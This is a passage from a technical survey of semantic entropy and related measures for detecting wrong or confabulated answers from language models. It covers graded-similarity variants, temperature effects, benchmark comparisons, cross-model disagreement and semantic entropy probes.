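Several groups have therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a degree of similarity. In the simplest version, Grewal and colleagues measure uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The two mitochondria answers have a similarity of 0.974, so that pair adds almost nothing to the uncertainty.

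They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 and Mistral 7B with three sets of short questions, drawing five answers at a temperature of 0.5, and report that it matched or beat semantic entropy on every model and question set. On NQ Open, a set of real search queries, they also compared the two measures at their best thresholds. With Llama, the embedding measure accepted 78% of right answers against 65% for semantic entropy, but it also accepted 26% of wrong ones against 17%. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 52 points for the embedding measure and 49 for semantic entropy. For the other two models, the embedding measure widened the gap by 4 and 7 points. Part of the apparent gain therefore comes from a more lenient threshold. Answers with similar embeddings can also differ in meaning. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" would probably have very similar embeddings, though sotorasib targets only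 G12C.

**Kernel Language Entropy.** Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), keep the entailment classifier but use its labels as degrees. For each pair of answers, they add the scores for the two directions, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. The sums form a matrix $W$ of connection strengths. With $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums, they compute

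$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}, \qquad \text{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

$K$ is called a heat kernel because it describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others along the connections, and $t$ sets how far it spreads. The method rescales $K$ so that its diagonal sums to one, then takes the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which physicists call von Neumann entropy. When the answers are strongly connected, a few large eigenvalues make up most of the total, so the entropy is low.

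With two answers and $t = 0.3$, the result is 0.54 nats if each implies the other, 0.60 if one implies the other but the reverse is neutral, 0.65 if both directions are neutral, and 0.69 if they contradict each other. Semantic entropy would give zero in the first case and 0.69 in the rest. The two scales differ, since even equivalent answers score above zero with this kernel.

The method reproduces semantic entropy exactly with a different kernel, which assigns $p/m$ to every pair within a cluster of $m$ answers and probability $p$, and zero to every pair across clusters. Each cluster then contributes a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to $p$, so the entropy of the eigenvalues is semantic entropy.

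Nikitin and colleagues tested twelve Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five datasets covering trivia, search queries, reading comprehension, biomedicine and arithmetic. The heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 model-dataset pairs. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on BioASQ. For Falcon 40B, it rose by only 0.01 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.78 to 0.76 on search queries.

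**Nearest-neighbour entropy.** Nguyen and colleagues do without clusters altogether and score each answer by how similar it is to the others:

$$g_i = \sum_{j} e^{f(a_i, a_j)/\tau}, \qquad \text{SNNE} = -\frac{\log g_1 + \dots + \log g_n}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the similarity of answers $a_i$ and $a_j$, and the scale $\tau$ determines how much the closest neighbours dominate the sum $g_i$. An answer with many near neighbours has a large sum, which lowers the score, while an isolated answer raises it. If we replace the exponential with 1 for two answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, $g_i$ is the size of the cluster containing $a_i$. The score then equals discrete semantic entropy minus the constant log $n$, so it ranks questions in the same order as discrete semantic entropy.

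The best-performing similarity measure was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. With $\tau = 1$, the score is −3.30 for ten identical answers and −2.46 for ten answers with no words in common. ROUGE-L compares words rather than meanings, but word overlap falls gradually as answers gain details, a change the entailment test can't detect.

Nguyen and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation with Phi-3 and Llama 3, and report better results than with semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues ranked it sixth of eleven measures, ahead of ordinary semantic entropy but behind Kernel Language Entropy, which was among the top three.

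**Embedding Semantic Entropy.** Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, return to distinct clusters but form them from embeddings of the question and answer together. An algorithm named K-medoids picks $K$ of the answers as cluster centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. To choose $K$, they use the Davies–Bouldin index:

$$R_i = \max_{j \neq i} \frac{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}{d_{ij}}, \qquad DB = \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_K}{K}$$

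Here $\sigma_i$ is the spread of cluster $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between clusters $i$ and $j$, so a lower index means tighter and better separated clusters. They reject any grouping in which a cluster's average distance from its centre exceeds a threshold, and stop adding clusters once the index no longer improves much. Finally, they compute the usual entropy over clusters, weighted by token probabilities.

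They tested four older models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Gemma and two versions of Llama 2) on five sets of short questions. Embedding clustering gave a slightly higher AUROC than entailment clustering in most of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.796 against 0.791 for Falcon and 0.801 against 0.784 for the base Llama 2 model, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. The comparison also favoured embedding clustering, because they tuned its thresholds for the best AUROC on each model and dataset, which requires graded answers. They conclude only that embeddings can replace the entailment classifier with little loss, and that the resulting clusters are easier to inspect.

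The procedure handles answers that all agree or all differ poorly. Unless all the embeddings are practically identical, it sorts the answers into at least two clusters, but always fewer clusters than there are answers. Ten paraphrases of the right answer therefore can't score zero, and ten unrelated answers can't each have their own cluster.

Results for the graded measures also vary between studies. Kernel Language Entropy beat semantic entropy in most of Nikitin and colleagues' tests, but Raveendran and colleagues found that it performed worse on eight of the ten combinations with Falcon and the base Llama 2 model. Pan and colleagues found that it performed worse than uncorrected entropy at every sample size. There is good reason to think that using degrees of similarity helps with long answers, but no version reliably performs best.

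### The effect of temperature

A lower temperature usually lowers semantic entropy and also affects the sampling error. Suppose a model picks between three one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.90 nats to 0.59. Ten draws miss the least likely answer 35% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 80% of the time at 0.5.

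Raising the temperature can lower the entropy when an answer has more than one token, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows with a toy model of two-token texts. The first token leads either to a near-certain second token or to a near coin-flip, and the coin-flip branch is slightly more likely, at 51%. A low temperature exaggerates this preference, so more samples take the unpredictable branch. Raising the temperature evens out the first choice, so more samples take the predictable one. Working through the example gives an entropy that falls from 1.077 nats at a temperature of 0.1 to 1.053 at 0.5, then rises again. The dip is tiny and concerns entropy over strings, but it rules out any fixed formula for converting values from one temperature to another.

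Weighted semantic entropy can also use the wrong weights when the sampling temperature isn't 1. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's interface and the widely used software vLLM typically return token probabilities for a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user chose. Someone who samples at 0.5 and uses those probabilities therefore weights the answers by the wrong distribution. Discrete semantic entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't use token probabilities.

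### What to hold fixed when comparing values

Two semantic entropy values are comparable only if they were computed with the same number of samples, sampling cut-offs, clustering model and entailment rule, as well as the same temperature, formula and logarithm base. Dividing each value by its maximum, log $n$, doesn't make values from different sample sizes comparable, because the number of meanings the samples miss depends on the model's distribution as well as on $n$.

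The same settings can produce different errors for different models. In McCabe and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the mean squared error of the uncorrected estimate with ten samples was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.68 for Llama 3.1. The estimate tends to fall furthest below the true semantic entropy when there are many rare meanings, so the measured gap between a certain and an uncertain model is likely to be smaller than the real one.

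Answer length matters just as much, because a model that gives longer answers can score higher than one with the same knowledge that gives shorter answers. Rewording a prompt can also raise a single model's score if it leads to longer answers. Anyone comparing prompts should therefore ask for the same answer format in each, check that the answers are of similar length, and cluster them all with the same model.

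Comparing AUROCs across studies requires similar caution, because they also depend on how each study marks answers as right or wrong. Grewal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was above 0.3, whereas Nikitin and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to judge correctness. A difference in AUROC of a few hundredths between two such studies could come from the marking alone.

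## Does high semantic entropy mean that an answer is wrong?

An answer with high semantic entropy is more likely to be wrong, but many such answers are right. How many depends on how often the model is wrong overall, whether its mistakes change from one sample to the next, and whether the question has only one right answer.

### The 2024 experiments

The averages in the *Nature* paper cover all 30 pairings of six models with five datasets. Farquhar and colleagues used the chat versions of LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They took 400 test questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ, NQ-Open, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and SVAMP (elementary maths word problems). They withheld the passages that come with some of these questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them, so the results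 come from models that were often wrong.

They compared semantic entropy with entropy over strings and with two other scores. P(True) is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The prompt lists the model's sampled answers and then its best answer, and the score is the probability the model gives to the option "True". Their prompt also included up to 20 solved examples. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct, which requires a set of graded answers.

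Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, well above P(True) at 0.698, entropy over strings at 0.691 and embedding regression at 0.687. Its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models. Embedding regression got worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

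Embedding regression can in principle detect consistent mistakes as well as arbitrary ones, yet it did worse than semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that confabulations were a main category of the models' errors. That is plausible for these models, but it doesn't strictly follow, since the regression classifier may just have been bad at detecting every kind of error.

### Results on newer models

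Later comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy, mostly because they include a simpler measure, sequence probability. This is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave, so it needs only one run of the model. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025) that many studies leave it out, although it is hard to outperform on short answers.

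They tested Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. They measured the prediction–rejection ratio, which shows how much average answer quality improves as a tester discards the most uncertain answers. The ratio is 1 if ranking the answers by uncertainty orders them perfectly by quality, and 0 if the ranking is no better than random. The table gives the ratio by answer length. "Pairwise disagreement" is one minus the average entailment score over all pairs of sampled answers, with no clustering.

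| Answer length (characters) | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

A very short answer can hardly vary in wording, so its probability already reflects the model's confidence in the meaning. The probability of a longer answer also depends on the wording. Some of the pattern may come from the tasks rather than from answer length, since multiple-choice questions produce the shortest answers and worked mathematics some of the longest. Pairwise disagreement matched or beat semantic entropy at every length.

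*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda et al., 2026) tested newer models, using both the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B. Across six sets of short-answer questions, semantic entropy's prediction–rejection ratio averaged 0.29 to 0.41, depending on the model. For the three instruction-trained models, it scored at most 0.03 higher than sequence probability, which is within the margin of error. For the base versions of Gemma and Qwen, it scored 0.07 and 0.06 lower. P(True) scored between −0.11 and 0.11, which is close to random.

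They also measured how much the samples differ from the one answer the model gave. This measure beat semantic entropy for five of the six models. It also has the conceptual advantage of assessing the particular answer the user sees. Semantic entropy gives a question one value, whichever answer that is. If nine of ten samples agree, the value is low even when the user sees the one that differs.

Both studies ran semantic entropy with the LM-Polygraph library, which uses the 2023 formula by default, so these comparisons may understate how well the 2024 version performs. But the difference in formula doesn't overturn the finding on short answers, because any version of semantic entropy needs several samples to do about as well as a score computed from a single sample.

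The AUROC of semantic entropy for recent small models depends heavily on the questions. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports AUROCs on TriviaQA of 0.816 for Qwen3 8B, 0.786 for Qwen3 4B and 0.851 for Llama 3.1 8B, in line with the *Nature* results. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the AUROCs for the same models were 0.637, 0.605 and 0.706. Semantic entropy was the best of five methods for two of the three models on TriviaQA and for none on MMLU.

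*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports one set of results in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.699, against 0.694 for mean token entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer. In another set, where about 98% of the answers were wrong, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.459 ± 0.045, which is about chance (0.5). With so few right answers for comparison, those results could reveal little about how well any method works.

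Asking the model how confident it is may also work better than it used to. Vashurin and colleagues found that stated confidence clearly beat the other methods on MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, but sampling-based methods still did better on TriviaQA and CoQA.

### The consistency hypothesis

All methods that compare samples assume that answers which agree with each other are more likely to be right. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements that can be tested:

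- **Sim-Correct:** a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
- **Sim-Separate:** right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- **Sim-Any:** a right answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only Sim-Any is of direct use in practice, because the other two require knowing which answers are right. For question $i$, let $s_i^{j,k}$ be the similarity of answers $j$ and $k$, and $\mathcal{Y}_i^*$ the set of right answers. Sim-Any then compares the averages of two sets:

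$$S_i^C = \{s_i^{j,k} : j \in \mathcal{Y}_i^*,\ k \neq j\}, \qquad S_i^I = \{s_i^{j,k} : j \notin \mathcal{Y}_i^*,\ k \neq j\}, \qquad \mu_i^C > \mu_i^I$$

The ten earlier answers about Australia's capital were six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. If similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 otherwise, each Canberra answer matches five of the other nine, so the right answers have an average similarity to the other nine of 0.56. The four wrong answers average 0.17, so Sim-Any holds. If the model gave the same ten answers when asked which city hosted the 2000 Olympics, Sydney would be right. The right answers would then average 0.22 and the wrong ones 0.48, so Sim-Any would fail. Semantic entropy is 0.90 nats in both cases.

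Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating questions into database queries. They ran a one-sided t-test for each statement and counted it as verified if the p-value was at most 0.05. A single question often provides too little data, so they also pooled questions into groups of different sizes. Their main summary figure is the largest ratio of groups to questions at which at least 80% of the groups pass. A ratio of 1 means that the statement is verified for at least 80% of individual questions, while 0.1 means that the questions have to be pooled in groups of ten.

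Xiao and colleagues report that the hypothesis was prevalent across these settings, and that confidence scores built on Sim-Any could outperform the closest existing methods. They say the hypothesis holds to different degrees in different datasets, and warn that a difference in averages over a whole dataset is a poor guide to individual questions. If a model gives many matching right answers to easy questions and differing wrong answers to hard ones, the hypothesis easily passes the pooled test, even if the wrong answers to some questions agree.

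For semantic entropy, the pooled pattern is still useful evidence, since the method ranks questions rather than answers to the same question. But the test makes the hypothesis look stronger than it is, for two reasons. Each answer appears in many pairs, so the similarities are not independent and the t-test overstates their significance. Also, Xiao and colleagues give sharing enough words with a reference answer as a criterion for correctness in question answering and summaries. If answers are judged this way, the criterion itself will tend to make right answers resemble each other.

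### When a model repeats a wrong answer

Fadeeva and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria and answers "Canberra" in all five samples, although the right answer is Melbourne. More samples wouldn't help much, because the model in the illustration gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90. Farquhar told the University of Oxford that confident, systematic failures like this are the most dangerous.

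A different model may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compared a model's answers with those of other models. If $s_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ is the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models, then

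$$AU = 1 - s_{\text{self}}, \qquad EU = s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}}, \qquad TU = AU + EU = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

AU, EU and TU stand for aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, $s_{\text{self}}$ is 1 and AU is zero. If those answers have an average similarity of 0.6 to other models' answers, EU is 0.4. AU uses embeddings instead of clusters, but Hamidieh and colleagues consider it similar to semantic entropy in practice.

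They used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ten tasks with 100 prompts each. Llama 3 70B judged whether the answers were correct. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers for both measures, computing AU from ten answers by one model and TU from two answers by each of the five.

Disagreement between models, or epistemic uncertainty (EU), was most useful for detecting wrong answers when a model's own answers were consistent, meaning that aleatoric uncertainty (AU) was low. Among the 5% of cases with the lowest AU, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Across all models and tasks, AUROC rose from 0.707 with AU alone to 0.746 with total uncertainty (TU), which combines AU and EU.

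The largest average gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German. The last two are less reliable. The models answered 93% to 97% of the 100 CoQA questions correctly, so each AUROC depends on only three to seven wrong answers. The HotpotQA gain is more reliable because each model got 29 to 42 questions wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, AU had an AUROC of 0.483, slightly worse than chance, and TU had an AUROC of 0.679.

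Hamidieh and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on Mistral 7B. Its AUROC averaged 0.584 over eight tasks, compared with 0.718 for TU and 0.572 for sequence probability. It scored only 0.514 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where confident errors are likely. It scored 0.637 on TriviaQA, far below the values of about 0.8 in other studies, which suggests that the small sample, the temperature of 0.7 or the choice of estimator also lowered the results.

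Wrong answers may be harder to detect in more capable models. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, AU had an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while TU scored 0.70 and 0.58. With Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, both measures tended to get worse on TriviaQA as the models grew. One explanation is that larger models make fewer arbitrary mistakes, so a larger share of their mistakes are consistent. But Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline between 7 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also well behind today's leading models.

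Comparing models can't reveal an error that they all share. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree because their training data is similar. On TruthfulQA, TU scored between 0.456 and 0.625, and it did worse than AU for two of the five models. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the variety of valid answers, but shared misconceptions would have the same effect.

### When a question has several right answers

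If a model asked to name a continent gives each of the seven equally often, semantic entropy is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, and every answer is right. A model that guesses evenly among seven candidates for the capital of an obscure province has the same semantic entropy, but at most one in seven of its answers is right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the question and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

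A news article, for example, has many acceptable summaries. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, Hamidieh and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.16) between AU and summary quality, measured by ROUGE, so greater disagreement went with slightly better summaries. On translation, where good answers resemble each other more, the correlation was −0.32, meaning that greater disagreement went with worse translations, as one would hope.

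Adding other models doesn't solve this problem, and can make it worse. EU detected errors best on datasets where the models got the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72), and worst where each model succeeded on different questions. Adding models can hurt even in mathematics, where a question has one right result, because the steps can be written out in many ways. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TU lowered the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.727 to 0.626.

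Reading the clusters often shows whether the different answers can all be right. "Africa" and "Asia" are both right answers to "Name a continent", but at most one of "Canberra" and "Sydney" can be the capital of Australia.

### What high and low values allow a reader to infer

When the clusters contradict each other, high semantic entropy does mean that some of the sampled answers are wrong, because at most one cluster can be right. The share of wrong answers is at least one minus the share of the largest cluster. If ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, at least four are wrong, and if all ten contradict each other, at least nine are. This holds regardless of the model's knowledge, provided the clustering is correct, but the answer the user sees may still be right.

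How likely a high-entropy answer is to be wrong depends on the model's overall error rate. Suppose a threshold flags 70% of wrong answers and 27% of right ones. These rates roughly match an AUROC of 0.79 if the scores follow bell curves. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

| | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 280 of 400 | 35 of 50 |
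| Right answers flagged | 162 of 600 | 257 of 950 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 63% | 12% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 22% | 2% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. For the weaker model, a flagged answer is probably wrong, while for the stronger one about seven in eight flagged answers are right. Rejecting the stronger model's flagged answers outright would therefore usually be a mistake, but a flag is still a reason to check. The *Nature* experiments withheld the passages to make the questions harder, so they are closer to the first column than many everyday uses are.

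In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues write that low semantic entropy lets a user be "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error. This conclusion requires enough samples and applies only to the wording used. The model may still have learned something false, and checking for that requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reliable reference or, less securely, a model with different training data.

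## Is semantic entropy a white-box measure?

Most versions of semantic entropy are not white-box in the strict sense, because they use nothing from inside the network. Discrete semantic entropy needs only the text of the sampled answers. The original estimator also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services return and others do not. Only semantic entropy probes need access to the network itself, because they are small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Semantic Entropy Probes*.

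| Variant | Access needed | Independence from the output text |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text of several answers | None: the text is the only input |
| Probability-weighted semantic entropy | Text of several answers and their token probabilities | Little: sampling draws the text from these same probabilities |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations from one run of the model | Partial: the input is internal, but the training labels come from sampled text |

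### How authors classify it

Recent papers use three different names for access to token probabilities, so a reader has to check which inputs a study used. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) uses "white-box" for methods based on token probabilities and counts the discrete variant of semantic entropy as black-box. It notes in a footnote that token probabilities can replace the counts where available. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, reserves "white-box" for methods that use hidden states or attention. It calls token probabilities "gray-box" and puts semantic entropy in that group. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes token probabilities as a black-box signal, since some commercial interfaces return them.

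*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) treats discrete semantic entropy as a function of the model's output distribution alone. With a fixed clustering method, two models with the same output distribution have the same semantic entropy, however different they are inside. The same holds for the probability-weighted variant. Anyone who sampled enough answers could work out the token probabilities from the text, so access to them reduces the sampling needed but adds no evidence from outside the model's behaviour.

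### What token probabilities add to counts

Weighting clusters by token probability seems to add little. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete variant detected errors about as well as the weighted one. Neither ranked highly in McCabe and colleagues' comparison of eleven measures. Kossen and colleagues used the discrete variant to label their training data, partly because it avoids comparing the probabilities of answers with different lengths.

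Weighting can't help when every sampled answer has the same meaning, because rescaling gives a single cluster a share of 1. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer with probability 0.8. If we sample ten answers, all ten will match that answer about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and both variants of semantic entropy will then be zero. The token probability of 0.8 still indicates some doubt, but only a measure that uses it directly can detect that doubt.

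Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested such measures on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They used seven datasets, including financial questions and amounts on handwritten cheques. Among the questions that a model got wrong, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% to 99%, depending on the dataset. Their simplest alternative, TopK, adds two quantities:

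$$U_{\text{TopK}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i^{(k)} + \operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{\ell}_i)$$

Here $H_i^{(k)}$ is the average entropy over the $k$ most probable tokens at each position in answer $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in that answer. The score is high if the model's predictions of individual tokens were uncertain, or if its confidence varied from one answer to the next.

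The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. The "graded" column is for a von Neumann entropy. Like Kernel Language Entropy, this measure uses degrees of similarity between answers and needs only their text.

| Dataset | Discrete semantic entropy | Graded, text only | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
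| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions on long texts | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Averaged over the seven datasets, discrete semantic entropy scores 0.55, the graded measure 0.65 and TopK 0.69. The graded measure uses no token probabilities, yet it achieves about two thirds of TopK's apparent advantage over semantic entropy. Semantic entropy probably scores lower because of how the answers are clustered. Pawar and colleagues group answers whose embeddings are similar enough, so answers that differ by one digit or one year can easily end up in the same cluster. In one of their examples, the right answer is "December 15, 2022" and the model gives the same day in 2021. A single cluster in their data doesn't always mean that the model repeated itself, so 99% is probably too high as an estimate of consistent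 errors.

The graded measure is not reliable either. On the financial summaries it scored 0.750 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.468 for GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate token per position for GPT-5.4, which makes the entropy term in TopK zero. The TopK column therefore reflects only how much confidence varied between answers.

Token probabilities also miss many errors. Among wrong answers with a single cluster, between 21% and 56% had a lower TopK score than the median for questions the model got right. A classifier trained on both token probabilities and meaning worked best overall. It had or shared the highest AUROC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, while measures based only on meaning did so in one. However, the classifier needs graded answers from the same kind of task, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped at least one other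 method's.

### The answer instability study

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) studies text-only measures, though it is easy to misread as a test of what token probabilities add. It proposes "answer instability", the entropy of a model's final answers over repeated runs of one prompt. Because the prompt stays the same, this measures repeatability and not sensitivity to rewording, as the name might suggest. The study used 130 prompts with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled five answers for each of the 520 prompt-model pairs at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a rule to follow, such as writing a sentence without digits.

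They report that answer instability performed about as well as semantic entropy. The two measures had the same AUROC on Claude Sonnet (0.799) and on Claude Haiku (0.750). Answer instability scored higher on GPT-4o-mini (0.793 against 0.766) and GPT-4o (0.643 against 0.609), though the paper gives the same confidence interval for both measures on GPT-4o, which fits poorly with the reported gap. But their version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match after removing differences in format. They acknowledge that this is functionally equivalent to their own measure, so the two were bound to agree. The result shows that numerical or one-letter answers don't need an entailment model. It doesn't show whether this holds for free text, and the study did not test token probabilities.

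All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 pairs, and 40 of those (9.5%) were wrong. Of the 99 pairs with some disagreement, 61 (61.6%) were wrong. Disagreement was a strong warning sign, but about 40% of all errors occurred when all five answers agreed.

The AUROC of 0.963 for the rule-following prompts deserves less weight because the software recorded only whether each output obeyed the rule, which is also the criterion for a correct answer. Computing the entropy of those pass-or-fail results therefore requires a way to check the answer, which most questions lack.

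### How semantic entropy probes work

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. Kossen and colleagues used logistic regression:

$$P(\text{high SE} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

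Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. They built the training set as follows:

1. Have the model answer a question once with greedy decoding, and save its hidden states.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute discrete semantic entropy.
3. After doing this for all the questions, label each value "high" or "low".
4. Train the classifier to predict the label from the saved hidden state.

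The cut-off between high and low is the value of $\gamma$ that makes the two groups as uniform as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \left[ \sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \geq \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2 \right]$$

$H_j$ is the semantic entropy of question $j$, and the barred terms are the group averages. For example, with values of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the cut-off falls between 0.3 and 1.6.

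The probe can be trained and used without knowing the right answers. Once trained, it needs only one run of the model, so it avoids nearly all the computation that sampling and clustering require. Kossen and colleagues took hidden states from the last token of the answer and from the last token of the prompt. A probe on the prompt gives its estimate before the model has written anything, so a system could decline a question without attempting it.

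The training questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open, with 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences. Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini generated the short answers, and Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B generated the full-sentence ones.

For short answers, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers generally worked better. Probes on the prompt did only slightly worse than probes on the answer. For full-sentence answers, intermediate layers more often gave the best results. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly encode the next token, which in a sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the claim.

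A probe can reach a high AUROC through a shortcut, such as recognising the type of question. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible. Kossen and colleagues think the very high values for Llama 2 7B on that dataset are probably due to the probe recognising these questions.

One experiment tested whether the probes track semantic entropy itself by adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high semantic entropy, mostly around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, although it had been trained without passages. This is good evidence, but adding a passage changes the hidden states in many ways. An irrelevant passage of similar length would be a useful control.

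### How well probes detect wrong answers

Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which are the same kind of classifier trained on whether the model's answer was right. When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the two performed about equally. The average AUROC of the semantic entropy probes was between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher, depending on the model.

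On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes did better than the accuracy probes for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. Kossen and colleagues think uncertainty is easier to find in a model's hidden states than correctness, because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts. Accuracy probes may also pick up features specific to one dataset, such as a subject the model knows well. Sampled semantic entropy still did better than either probe on the new datasets. All four datasets contain only factual questions, so these results don't show that a probe trained on trivia would work on code or long conversations.

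In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained probes on newer models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They took hidden states from the last prompt token and used the median as the cut-off between high and low. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the four models.

| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
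|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
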